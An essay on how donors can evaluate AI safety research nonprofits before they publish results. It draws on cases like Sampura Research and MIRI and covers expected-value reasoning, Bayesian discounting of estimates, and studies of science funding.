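# How a donor should judge an AI research organisation that has not yet published original results

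## What the donor is asked to decide, and on what evidence

Artificial intelligence (AI) research organisations study how AI systems work, build new ones, or look for ways to make them safe. Many are companies or university groups, but some are independent nonprofits. Most of the new nonprofits work on AI safety, the effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A large part of AI safety is alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what their developers or users intend. These nonprofits usually have little to sell, so they depend on donations.

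Some of these organisations seek a grant before results, meaning money given before the organisation has published original research of its own, even if its staff have published elsewhere. Requests range from a few hundred thousand dollars to more than a hundred million. The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Its biggest AI safety grant so far, which it reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research nonprofit.

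The donor has to decide whether to give, how much, for how long and on what terms. Research funders normally base these decisions on published work. They read the papers, or ask people who have read them, and look at whether other researchers use the findings. When an organisation has not yet published original results, the donor has to rely mainly on the founders' track record (past work that outsiders can check), a written plan, a budget, and the opinions of people who know the founders or the field.

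### What "no results yet" can mean

People use the phrase for at least three situations, and a donor who mixes them up will look for evidence in the wrong place.

Sometimes the founders are unknown outside a small circle, and they have a plan and perhaps some unpublished work. Looking into their past will not help much, because there is little to find. The donor has to generate new evidence, for instance by having a specialist question the founders about the plan, or by paying for a short piece of work and reading it.

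There is evidence about established researchers who leave a company or university to start their own organisation, often a lot of it, but it comes from another setting. A scientist at a large laboratory had colleagues who caught mistakes, computing power that someone else paid for, and managers who did the hiring. The donor needs to work out how much of the record was due to the researcher and how much to the employer, and whether someone who is good at research can also run an organisation.

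Sampura Research is an ordinary small case of this kind. Rishub Jain and Joshua Jacob, both formerly of Google, set it up as a nonprofit. NDTV Profit reported that by August 2026 they had raised $6.5 million and had pledges for another $4.2 million. *Sampura Research human AI complementarity for alignment*, the founders' own announcement, gives $7 million for the first year and $4 million in pledges, all from Coefficient Giving, apparently the same money in round numbers. They want to build better "judges", meaning humans, AI systems or combinations of the two that assess whether another AI system has acted correctly and as intended. Most researchers who work on this problem use AI systems as judges because that is faster and cheaper. Jain and Jacob are betting that people will have strengths that complement those of AI for many years.

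A donor can check much of Jain's record. He worked on AlphaFold, the protein-folding project that won a Nobel Prize, and joined the safety team at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI lab, in 2023. A year later he and colleagues published a paper in which human and AI overseers together identified vulnerabilities better than AI alone. The advantage was modest, and some of the team became discouraged. Jain thought he had only begun to explore the idea, his colleagues disagreed, and he left the team. This record is good evidence that Jain can do research, but it is also a reason for caution about his agenda, because people who had seen the same data first-hand thought less of the idea than he did. They may have been wrong, but a donor would still want to hear their reasons.

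Anyone who gives to Sampura later should not treat the $11 million grant as the founders' independent estimate of what the work needs. Jake Mendel, a program officer at Coefficient Giving, said in a syndicated story carried by NDTV Profit that Jain first asked for a small sum to cover research expenses, and that the funder encouraged him to return with a more ambitious proposal.

The outside criticism of Sampura concerns its plan, so Jain's publications, however good, do not answer it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the value of general benchmarks and wants evaluations fitted to the specific ways people use AI. A commenter on the founders' announcement asked how a leaderboard of judges could score matters on which reasonable people disagree, such as cultural bias, and whether better judges would help companies make their systems more capable as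 much as safer.

In the remaining situation, the organisation has worked for years and produced plenty of output, but the donor cannot evaluate any of it. Donors to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that produced highly abstract mathematical work on alignment, were in this position for much of the 2010s. Funding such an organisation is not strictly a grant before results, but it feels much the same to the donor, because a paper one cannot assess is hardly better than no paper. The donor needs a different remedy here, which is a competent reader with no stake in the answer. More output or a trial grant will not help, since the donor could not evaluate the new work either.

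A donor who demands publications from Sampura in its first month turns away people with a substantial record because they have not had time to write a paper. A donor can also make the opposite mistake with an older organisation, by treating the number of reports it has published as evidence of their quality.

### Who gives, and in what form

Foundations have an endowment and, usually, staff to investigate requests. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife Cari Tuna, holds about $10 billion, according to Observer, but Coefficient Giving researches and recommends its grants. Coefficient Giving also does this for other donors, and directed over $200 million for them in 2025, according to Tuna's account for Stanford PACS, the university's centre on philanthropy. It therefore works partly like a fund, in which many donors pool money or follow the same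 advice and let specialists choose the grants.

Wealthy individuals often do without such staff. Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, oversees a $1 billion foundation that has no website, accepts no applications and finds most of its grantees through his network, so founders outside that network have little chance. Other rich donors use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a sponsoring charity that donors pay into now and recommend gifts from later. The foundation of Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife Lori sent about $82 million to one of these in 2024, roughly two-thirds of its grants that year, and public filings do not show where the money finally goes. Donors cannot learn from what others funded or turned down if they cannot see it.

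Small donors, who give hundreds or thousands of dollars, can rarely interview founders or set terms, so they usually have to decide whose judgement to follow. Some employees of AI companies have a lot of money and enough technical knowledge to read a research plan, but no experience of making grants, and the people who ask them for money may be former colleagues.

Grants also differ in their terms. General support lets the organisation spend the money as it sees fit. Open Philanthropy gave the London Initiative for Safe AI $1,647,005 on these terms in 2025. A project grant pays for one defined piece of work. Open Philanthropy's *University of Michigan scalable oversight research*, for example, describes a $100,000 grant for a single professor's study of how to supervise AI systems. With a conditional grant, the funder promises money but pays it only if stated conditions hold. Resolution's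 *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains that $52 million of the $160 million depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work turns out to need.

What the donor has to judge depends on the type of grant. For a project grant, the donor needs to judge only whether one piece of work is worth doing and whether the applicant can do it. For general support, the donor has to judge the leadership, because the organisation is free to drop the plan the donor read and may do so within a year.

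### What an investor has and a donor lacks

Comparing a donation to a venture capital investment is misleading in several ways, even though commercial laboratories also raise money before they have results, and in far larger amounts.

An investor receives shares in a company. If one company out of twenty succeeds, the gain on its shares can cover the losses on the other nineteen. Donors can also accept many failures for the sake of a few large successes, an approach called hits-based giving, but they own nothing whose value would show which grants succeeded. When a company raises money again, new investors put a value on it, and a low valuation is a clear warning to the existing investors. A company that fails to find customers or further investors eventually closes, but a nonprofit can continue for as long as its donors renew their grants, so its failure may never become visible.

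It is unclear how much these advantages are worth in AI at present. Singh (2026) reports in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* that The Economist counted 29 new commercial AI laboratories, or "neolabs", that started over two years and raised $23 billion between them. Fewer than 35% had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published code, often as a research demonstration. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in June 2024, raised $1 billion within four months and has now reportedly raised $8 billion in total. It describes its one product as a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system that surpasses human abilities across a broad range of tasks.

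Other counts are higher. Radical Ventures' *The rise of the NeoLab* puts the total at more than 40 laboratories and $40 billion over three years. The venture firm Leonis Capital counts 119 laboratories and $94.3 billion since 2024, in a report the Chinese outlet 新浪科技 carried as *当估值变成招聘工具* (2026), but its count includes robotics and AI for science. The totals depend on what counts as a neolab, and both come from investors. Radical Ventures has a direct interest because it co-led a $1.2 billion first round for Discovery Loop, which four former Google employees founded in August 2026. According to Inc. Russia, Discovery Loop has disclosed no products, release dates or business model.

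Leonis Capital's analysis of how investors price neolabs is more useful here than its total. Biotechnology investors also pay for years of research before anyone knows whether the idea works, but clinical trials give them fixed stages, with endpoints set in advance and review by a regulator. Investors in neolabs have only scattered signals from outside. They base the price on the founders, the people who agree to join them and the enthusiasm of other investors, and a popular round can then be used to justify a higher price in the next. A price set this way is weak evidence about the research.

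Experienced investors have put $23 billion into laboratories with little to show, which indicates that people with money at stake think a founder's record predicts something. It does not show that they are right, or that a donor would be justified in doing the same. An investor can profit from a rising share price even if the laboratory never learns anything of use to the public, while a donor can hope only for the research.

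### How much money is involved

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 total. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover both new and established organisations. For example, they include more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which already has well-known publications on keeping untrustworthy AI systems under control.

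The decisions have also become faster. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. It says it is hurrying mainly because its staff think AI may transform society within a few years and want organisations in place before a possible wave of new donations.

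That wave is a projection. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger spoke of roughly $40 billion a year in additional giving if Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading independent AI companies, both listed their shares. The figure is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the listings would create $370 billion in philanthropic assets. Donors who spent 10% of that each year would give $37 billion. The $40 billion covers every cause, from global health to animal welfare. Asked how large Coefficient Giving itself might become, Berger said "we have basically no idea".

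By late November 2026, half of the condition had been met. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that Anthropic began trading on 19 November and that OpenAI may follow in 2027 at the earliest. In *'Voluntary, revocable'*, Canelakes (2026) estimates what Anthropic's listing might bring. The company's charitable fund, employees' pledged shares and the company's matching gifts came to about $144 billion at the closing price on 23 November, $12 billion less than an estimate from four days earlier, because the share price had dropped. The seven founders have also promised 80% of their holdings, worth $112 billion at the offer price, but Anthropic's prospectus describes these pledges as voluntary and revocable.

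The $144 billion is a stock of assets, whereas Berger's $40 billion is spending per year. At the same 10% rate, the assets would provide about $14 billion a year, again for all causes. Little of it is available to spend yet. Most shareholders are under a lock-up that bars them from selling for up to 180 days, and for the founders it can last a year. The company's fund has announced no timetable for distributions, and donor-advised funds have no annual payout requirement.

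A new safety organisation faces a further difficulty because, as Stan (2026) points out in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, the money for independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. A fall in their share prices would hit many safety nonprofits in the same month, including those that had hired staff in expectation of donations that nobody was obliged to make.

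## Whether to give before there are results

Donors who insist on results can fund only organisations that someone else has already funded. If every donor insisted, founders without money of their own could never start. People disagree about what the first donor needs to know. Some think it is enough to trust able people, some want an estimate of the odds of success, and some think most donors should keep their money until they have learned more.

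### Giving on trust

A new field has no journals of its own and few researchers who could cite its work, so a funder who asks for publications will hear mostly from people in established fields, where it is easier to publish. FreakTakes, a newsletter on the history of research and development, similarly complains that review panels at the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, can lean towards consensus work in existing fields, and that American venture capitalists prefer work that may turn a profit within ten years.

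The newsletter's model of a better funder is Warren Weaver, an applied mathematician who took over the Natural Sciences Division of the Rockefeller Foundation in 1932. Before then, the division had funded the best proposals in several broad areas until its money ran out. Weaver thought this spread the money too thinly. He had seen the instruments and models of physics transform chemistry, and he expected them to do the same for biology, where the optical microscope was almost the only instrument. For about two decades he put roughly 80% of his budget into a field that had no name until he called it "molecular biology" in 1938.

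For the first five years, many of the key experiments barely worked or did not run at all. In 1948 the physicist Leo Szilard still wondered whether entering such a young field was too risky. Watson and Crick described the structure of DNA in 1953. By 1965 the Nobel committees had awarded 18 prizes for molecular biology, and 15 of them went to people the foundation had supported, on average about two decades earlier. A funder who wanted results within three years would have stopped giving long before then.

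Weaver's case is a good example of what patience can achieve, but FreakTakes advocates the approach and chose him because he succeeded. Other funders may have made equally concentrated bets and got nothing, in which case few people would write about them. FreakTakes responds to the charge of luck by pointing out that Weaver also backed the crop research that led to the Green Revolution, the large rise in harvests in poor countries, and funded the 1956 Dartmouth conference on AI. That makes pure luck less likely, but a donor still can't tell from it how often such bets fail when other funders make them. The prize count is also weaker evidence of good selection than it looks, because a foundation that pays for much of a small field will have funded most of the field's prizewinners however it picks them.

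Weaver also knew the field he was funding well enough to tell a useful failure from a dead end, and he relied on the biologists Max Delbrück and Salvador Luria to recruit promising young people. The foundation's trustees took more on trust than he did. A donor who cannot follow the work of a new AI laboratory is in the trustees' position, and needs an adviser who knows the field as well as Weaver knew his.

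Supporters of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have made the same case for an AI organisation. Slate Star Codex's *Tumblr on MIRI* records a 2014 debate between the blog's author, Scott Alexander, who had once done odd jobs for the institute, and su3su2u1, a physicist working in machine learning. The physicist counted six peer-reviewed papers and 13 conference presentations in the institute's whole existence, and said that most physics students publish as much on their own in about half the time. MIRI's defenders replied that researchers cite people who work on the same problems, and that almost nobody else worked on MIRI's. They said the institute first had to create a research community, and that this work would look like publicity until it succeeded. Alexander pointed to the growing public interest in AI risk, but admitted that it took "a certain level of faith" to credit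 MIRI with it.

The physicist was willing to judge MIRI differently if it later became productive, but said that its past was all he had to go on. As an example of misplaced trust, he cited BlackLight Power, which he said was run by a crackpot who hoped to get energy from water. The company had raised nearly $100 million over two decades, and its backers included well-known people in the energy industry.

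A promising organisation in a new field would publish little at first, and so would one that was getting nowhere. A lack of papers is therefore weak evidence against a young organisation and no evidence in its favour. A donor who gives on trust still needs evidence that distinguishes the two, usually knowledge of the people involved.

More recently, when prospective donors wanted a list of outputs and budgets, a MIRI employee described what the institute offers as a series of unusual experiments, most of which fail while a few succeed on a large scale. He counted the research on the mathematical foundations of agency and the institute's 2025 book on superintelligence among the successes. A large research effort in 2020 and 2021 produced essentially nothing, though he still thought it had been the right thing to try. He advised donors who want a specific, known product to give less to MIRI.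 One prospective donor asked how the institute could tell that its successes were successes, and what they implied about future projects. He admitted he could say little about the second question because MIRI intends to try things unlike anything it has done before, which leaves donors almost nothing to judge except the staff.

### Treating the grant as a bet

Open Philanthropy set out its alternative in a 2016 essay on hits-based giving by Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell and then led Open Philanthropy. He wrote that if the possible benefit was large enough, the organisation was open to funding work that was more than 90% likely to fail. It did not require strong evidence beforehand or defer to conventional wisdom. His examples of hits included the Rockefeller Foundation's crop research and Katharine McCormick's funding of the work that led to the contraceptive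 pill.

Betting on an organisation resembles giving on trust, since neither approach waits for results, but a donor who bets needs to estimate the odds and the payoff. Suppose an organisation has a 10% chance of doing 50 units of good and otherwise does none. Its expected value, each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up, is 5 units, which beats a safe grant that does 1. If the true chance is 1%, the expected value is only half a unit and the safe grant is better. The decision therefore depends on telling 10% from 1%, and a donor can learn very little from one failure about which it was.

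A funder can learn more from many grants than from one. If twenty independent grants each have a 10% chance of success, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. If all twenty fail, the funder should suspect that the odds were worse than it thought, because the chance of twenty failures is 12% if each grant had a 10% chance of success, but 82% if each had a 1% chance. Grants in AI safety are often not independent, since several organisations may depend on the same guess about how future AI systems will work or whether companies will use the findings, and they will all fail if that guess is wrong.

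Weaver's record does not show that spreading money across many long shots works, because he hardly spread it at all. FreakTakes concludes from it that AI's new philanthropists should concentrate their budgets on a few people, because they cannot match his results by diversifying. In a footnote, it accepts that even $1 billion a year might be enough to diversify in cheaper subjects.

A small donor who can make only one grant need not worry much about being unable to spread the risk. If many donors each back a different organisation, together they fund the same spread of grants as a foundation would. The small donor's main disadvantage is in judging how likely an organisation is to succeed, because a foundation can pay someone to study a field for years.

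### Waiting until more is known

GiveWell began by looking for charities with strong evidence behind them, mostly in global health. Supporters of the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was called until 2013, asked GiveWell several times for its opinion. In GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed at the subject. But he did not think the institute was a strong opportunity for a donor. He preferred projects with some tangible effect in the short or medium term, because the people running them would find out sooner if they were wrong.

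His later essay, GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), adds a reason: if donors give to whichever charity has the highest estimated value, however weak the support for that estimate, a charity gains by choosing an ambitious cause and disclosing nothing that might lower its estimate.

In a published email conversation, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser (2014) discussed what an ordinary donor should do. Eliezer Yudkowsky was MIRI's best-known researcher and Luke Muehlhauser its executive director. Karnofsky compared the donor to a dentist who knows nothing about Africa but wants to spend a week helping it as much as possible. He would tell the dentist to do dentistry that week. Similarly, he thought people who have studied global health but not AI should give to global health until they know more.

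Yudkowsky thought it very unlikely that the charity which saves the most lives per dollar today is also the one that does most for the distant future. Karnofsky replied that he was not claiming this, but describing what a person with a particular state of knowledge ought to do. Yudkowsky found that much more reasonable. Karnofsky thought they still disagreed about how much study a donor needs before giving to reduce risks to that future. He set a demanding standard for MIRI. A donor should either know its staff well, including what they had done to test themselves, or have made a serious effort to collect the best criticisms from people who understand AI. A donor can meet this standard before an organisation has published anything, but doing so takes time that many donors do not have.

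A donor can also save money for the cause without choosing an organisation yet. In 2012 Karnofsky suggested that people determined to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of permanent damage to humanity's future) put their money in a donor-advised fund and grant it later. Muehlhauser answered that the institute was improving quickly and that reforming it would probably be easier than starting a better one. A reader asked Karnofsky what achievements would satisfy him, and how likely a suitable organisation was to appear within ten years if donors used such funds instead. The main weakness of waiting is that evidence about an organisation comes from its work, which someone has to pay for.

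An invented example shows when waiting is worthwhile. A new organisation has a 20% chance of being excellent, in which case a grant does 10 units of good, and otherwise the grant does none. Giving to it now is worth 2 units on average, while a proven charity would do 3 with the same money. A donor who waits a year for a reliable sign of quality can then choose between them. If the delay halves what the new organisation can achieve, waiting is worth 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.4 units, more than giving to either now. If the chance of excellence is 50%, giving to the new organisation now is better, because it is worth 5 units and waiting is worth only 4. Waiting also depends on someone else funding the organisation during the year, since otherwise it can't produce the sign of quality.

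A donor should wait when the odds look poor and good evidence is coming, and should give soon when delay would destroy most of the grant's value. The staff of Coefficient Giving think AI may transform society within a few years, and if they are right, a year's delay could lose much of that value. A donor who expects slower change can wait longer. If the projected wave of new donations arrives, however, money saved today will be spent when other money is plentiful, and a new organisation may need it less.

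### The argument from a tiny chance

Some donors have tried to avoid judging an organisation's prospects by arguing that preventing human extinction would be so valuable that even a minute chance of success justifies a donation. On this view, it hardly matters whether the organisation has results or a good plan.

The journalist Dylan Matthews, whom Slate Star Codex quotes, worked with a figure of 10<sup>52</sup> possible future lives. If a donation cuts the chance of extinction by 10<sup>-17</sup>, it saves an expected 10<sup>35</sup> lives. If it cuts the chance by 10<sup>-65</sup>, it saves an expected 10<sup>-13</sup> lives, which is practically none. Matthews objects that the argument for donating works only if someone can tell these two probabilities apart, and that nobody understands the risks well enough to do so.

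Karnofsky rejected the argument in 2012, in a long criticism of the Singularity Institute's ideas about AI and its competence as an organisation. Supporters had told him that the goal was important enough to make the institute a good investment even if its arguments were weak and its staff unimpressive. He called this a form of "Pascal's Mugging", after a thought experiment in which a stranger threatens to use magic to harm an unimaginable number of people unless the victim hands over a few dollars. If the stranger names a large enough number, paying has the higher expected value on a naive calculation.

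Karnofsky did not object to small probabilities as such. In the comments under GiveWell's 2010 post, the philosopher Nick Beckstead defended acting on long odds by pointing out that a single vote in an American swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding a presidential election, yet voting can be reasonable because the result affects so many people. Karnofsky answered that he would pay to avert a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths if he had high confidence in the figures. By a mugging he meant a case where he had no sense of the probability except that it seemed very low. Beckstead replied that people who cannot give an exact probability can often be confident that it is above some threshold. Karnofsky agreed that this would change the conclusion for someone who could set such a threshold, but he could not set one for the institute.

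The institute's leaders did not defend the argument either. Muehlhauser replied in 2012 that Yudkowsky and some of his colleagues did not use it and claimed the probability of a large impact was not tiny. In 2014, Karnofsky recalled telling people who said "if there's even a chance" that Yudkowsky also considered this reasoning invalid.

In *Pascal's Wager Is Defined by Low Probabilities Not by Large Payoffs*, Yudkowsky distinguishes the chance that a whole effort succeeds from the share of that chance that one more dollar buys. Suppose a $1 billion research programme has a 5% chance of preventing a catastrophe. A $1,000 donation buys only about a one in 20 million chance, because it is a small part of a large effort with reasonable odds. The donation becomes a Pascal's wager when the entire programme has a tiny chance of success and the donor treats the size of the payoff as reason enough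 to give.

So by 2012 neither the institute's critic nor its leaders relied on a tiny chance of success. They disagreed about whether the institute's chance was more than tiny, which the size of the stakes cannot settle. A donor may also think AI safety research as a whole has a good chance of helping but doubt that one new organisation will contribute much. Muehlhauser conceded in the 2014 conversation that the institute had given outsiders little evidence to judge it by, since its researchers mostly lacked the usual credentials and did not submit their arguments to peer review.

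### Discounting an uncertain estimate

In most requests, a founder or adviser estimates that the work could do perhaps a hundred times as much good as an ordinary grant, and gives a few plausible reasons. These requests do not depend on a one-in-a-trillion chance, but the donor still has to decide how far to believe the estimate.

GiveWell's 2011 essay approaches this through restaurant reviews. Most people would prefer a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars to one with three reviews averaging 5. Karnofsky describes a beer-rating website that handles such cases by giving every beer ten imaginary reviews at the site's average score, which was then 3.66. Under the same rule, the restaurant with three perfect reviews would score about 4.0 and the one with 200 reviews about 4.7. The imaginary reviews are a prior, a belief held before seeing the evidence.

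Estimates of a charity's value do not come with a number of reviews, so Karnofsky used a formula that Dario Amodei, later the chief executive of Anthropic, had worked out for him. Let *m* be the value the donor would expect from an organisation of this type before seeing the estimate, and *s* the spread of values around it. Let *x* be the estimate and *e* its typical error. If both the values and the errors follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the donor should expect:

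posterior mean = (m/s² + x/e²) / (1/s² + 1/e²)

The result is an average of the prior and the estimate, weighted towards the more precise of the two. Suppose the prior has a mean of 1 and a spread of 1, and the estimate is 100. If the estimate's typical error is 50, the result is (1 + 0.04) / (1 + 0.0004), or about 1.04, which is almost the same as the prior mean. If the error is 5, the result is about 4.8. The estimate counts as much as the prior only when its error is also 1, and the result is then 50.5.

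Karnofsky applied the formula to Pascal's Mugging by setting the prior mean at 0 and its spread at 1, and assuming that the error of an estimate *X* is as large as *X* itself. The adjusted value is then X/(X² + 1), so a claim of 1 is worth 0.5, a claim of 10 about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001. The more extravagant the promise, the less it should move the donor. He distrusted donors who multiply an estimate by 10% or 1% to be on the safe side, because a fixed discount still leaves the largest claim looking best.

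The discount matters even if nobody exaggerates. Coverage Critic's *The optimizer's curse & wrong-way reductions* (2019) explains an effect that Smith and Winkler described in 2006. A person who picks the option with the highest estimate from many will tend to be disappointed, even if the estimates are right on average, because an option often comes first partly because its estimate was too high. Suppose ten organisations are all worth exactly 1 and the donor's estimates have a typical error of 1. The highest estimate will be about 2.5 on average. Funders have this problem whenever they choose from many proposals.

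### Why the choice of prior matters so much

The severe discount in these examples comes mostly from assuming a normal distribution. An estimate of 100 lies 99 standard deviations above a prior of 1, which a normal distribution makes practically impossible. A donor who starts with that assumption has all but ruled out large successes before reading the proposal. *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*, a reply to Karnofsky, makes this its central objection. It adds, following Yudkowsky, that when a prior and a precise estimate barely overlap, the donor should suspect that one of them is wrong, because an average of the two may be a value that neither supports.

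Most research projects achieve little and a few achieve an enormous amount, so a heavy-tailed prior, which leaves real room for very large values, seems more realistic than a bell curve. A simple way to build one is to count in powers of ten, so that 0 stands for a value of 1, 1 for 10 and 2 for 100. If the prior is centred at 0 and the estimate at 2, with equal spreads, the same formula places the middle of the resulting distribution at 1, which means a median value of 10.

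If each spread is one power of ten, the estimate of 100 could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. That makes it much vaguer than the estimate of 100 with an error of 50, which the bell curve cut to 1.04, yet the resulting median is about ten times higher. The mean is even higher, about 38, because a few very good outcomes pull it up. An advocate should not make too much of this, because the same prior has a mean of about 14 before anyone offers an estimate, so a claim of 100 has raised the donor's expectation less than threefold.

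David Barry, who commented on GiveWell's essay, showed how much the assumed spread in charities' cost-effectiveness can alone change a conclusion. He took a health programme with an estimated cost of $100 per life saved and assumed that this was the figure for a charity in the top 5%. If the middle 95% of charities differ by a factor of ten, the typical one saves a life for about $260. If they differ by a factor of 10,000, the typical cost is about $4,500.

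The obvious remedy is to use a base rate, meaning how often similar organisations have succeeded, but the donor has to decide which organisations are similar. Karnofsky did not know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general. A new alignment nonprofit might be compared with all research nonprofits, with earlier safety organisations or with laboratories whose founders had comparable records, and the base rates could differ greatly. Karnofsky concluded that the calculation was usually too rough to carry out, and that he would rather state his intuition openly and let people criticise it. Coverage Critic goes further, calling it a mistake to express all uncertainty as precise probabilities.

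I would not throw the formula away.

The easiest way to make a large estimate more believable is often to reduce its error, and this helps a donor decide what to find out. Karnofsky gives more weight to a conclusion when several unrelated lines of evidence support it. The reply to his essay points out that repeated observations of one step leave the other steps as uncertain as before. If five former colleagues praise a founder's talent, the donor can be surer of the talent, but not much surer that the plan will work or that anyone will use the findings.

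*Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity* also warns against discounting twice. If a grantmaker has already reduced a founder's estimate to allow for the usual failure rate, a donor who applies the same discount again will be too pessimistic. The donor should ask how the grantmaker reached its figure before adjusting it. Karnofsky later agreed that his adjustment does not rule out existential risk charities. He thinks it rules out those that rely on the size of the stakes and offer no strong case for their own impact.

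### Telling a bet from an act of faith

A donor who is really making a bet can say, before giving the money, what failure would look like and what would make them stop giving. Asking about this reveals more than asking for a probability of success, since almost any donor can attach a probability to a grant.

The argument from a tiny chance fails this test. Suppose a donor starts with Matthews' more favourable figure, an expected 10<sup>35</sup> lives, and after ten disappointing years decides that the chance of success is a million times smaller. The expected benefit is still 10<sup>29</sup> lives, so the donor gives again. Karnofsky made a similar complaint under GiveWell's post in 2010, that most arguments for focusing on existential risk would sound equally good whatever the facts about the world, the proposal or the people involved.

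Giving on trust can pass the test. Weaver kept track of which failures were useful and which were dead ends, so he had a basis for deciding whether to stop. The MIRI employee who described the institute's experiments also said that colleagues' estimates of a project's chance of working turn out to be fairly accurate. If MIRI published those estimates in advance, along with what would count as success, donors could check that claim over time, even if most of the projects failed.

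A donor could stop for reasons other than a missing publication, such as a specialist finding a serious error that the founders cannot answer, or the departure of the researchers whose records justified the grant. The deadline has to suit the work, since a demand for finished results after three years would have ended Weaver's programme when its experiments were barely running. But the stopping condition must be specific enough for another person to tell whether it has been met. "If the work disappoints me" is too vague, because a donor who likes the founders can always decide to wait another year.

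## Judging the people and the organisation

A donor who gives general support is betting on an organisation's leaders, and needs to know whether they do good research and can run the organisation. Many founders can do only one of these. Most of the checking takes a few weeks of reading and phone calls, which is a small effort for a grant of several million dollars.

### Earlier work, and whether the skill carries over

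A donor can start with the founders' earlier papers, but a name on a paper is weak evidence of what that person contributed. Papers from large AI laboratories can have dozens of authors, and an outsider cannot tell who had the idea and who joined in the last month. The donor can ask a founder which decisions were theirs, then separately ask a co-author which decisions the founder made. It is a good sign if the two accounts agree, and a better one if the founder can describe a result that turned out to be wrong and how they found out. A list of famous projects mainly shows where the founder used to work if no colleague can name something the founder contributed.

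A researcher whose part in the work is clear may still never have done the job the grant pays for. The head of a new organisation has to choose a research direction without a manager's approval, persuade people to leave good jobs, and shut down projects that friends are working on. Sampura, for example, needs someone to recruit, manage and set priorities as well as do research. The donor can list what the job requires and look for one occasion when the founder did each thing. Someone who ran a team of six and closed a failing project after a year has done part of the job.

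An impressive record can also lead a donor to trust the founder's judgement too much on other subjects. Karnofsky argued in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* that people with strong achievements are often too busy to think carefully about unfamiliar questions, or have adapted their habits of thought to their main work. His example was successful machine learning researchers, who have not necessarily had the time or inclination to reflect on the long-term risks of AI. A founder's papers on training models are better evidence of skill at training models than of having chosen a safety problem worth solving.

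### What studies of scientists add

Some life science funders have long backed people rather than projects, and economists have tried to measure whether it works. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, an American foundation that appoints biomedical scientists for about five years at a time. It lets them change direction and is lenient at the first review. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly pays for defined projects, reviews them more often and tolerates failure less.

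One study compared 73 scientists whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes and relied on ordinary grants. It weighted the comparison group to resemble the Hughes scientists before appointment, and tracked how each group's output changed. Appointment raised the number of papers by 39%, and the number among the 1% most cited by 96%. The Hughes scientists also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, as one would expect of people who were trying riskier things.

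The weighting can correct only for recorded differences. The institute's selectors may have spotted promise that a publication list doesn't show, in which case some of the gap would have appeared without the appointment. The appointment also brought money and prestige as well as freedom, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The result doesn't support picking a star researcher and then asking for quarterly deliverables, because the scientists studied had years in which failure was tolerated.

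A donor who backs people also has to ask how much of their record is luck. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch grant for young scientists. The "Matthew effect" is the tendency of early success to bring more success. The funder ranks applicants by score and funds them in order until the money runs out. According to Chemistry World's *Award success can mean picking up twice the funding over a decade*, the study compared the six winners just above the cutoff with the six applicants just below it, and the two groups' applications were very hard to tell apart.

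Over the next eight years, the winners collected more than twice as much funding as losers with nearly identical scores. Bol also reported in *Inequality in science funding* (2018) that the winners from 2000 to 2008 were 50% more likely to be professors by the start of 2018. The gap arose partly because the losers stopped competing. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* adds that winners had more resources to put into further applications.

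Two equally able founders can have very different CVs because one scored slightly higher on a fellowship application at the age of thirty. Prizes, fellowships and earlier grants therefore deserve less weight than the work itself, and a donor who counts a fellowship and the professorship it led to as separate evidence is partly counting the same luck twice. The donor's own grant can have a similar effect. If a new AI organisation wins money from three other funders a year later, they may be responding to good work or just to the first grant.

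A founder with an early rejection is harder to judge. Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, followed junior scientists who applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005 for its standard research grant, worth $1.3 million over five years on average. They compared applicants who just missed the funding line with those who just cleared it. The two groups looked the same beforehand on everything the researchers measured. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the two groups later published about the same number of papers per person, but in the first five years 16.1% of the near-miss group's papers were among the 5% most cited in their field and year, against 13.3% for the near-winners. The gap was similar over the next five years.

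One near miss also led to a 12.6% chance of disappearing permanently from the NIH system over ten years, so the better hit rate applies only to the scientists who stayed. If those who left are counted as producing nothing, the near-miss group's lead in hits per original applicant falls from 21% to well under 10%.

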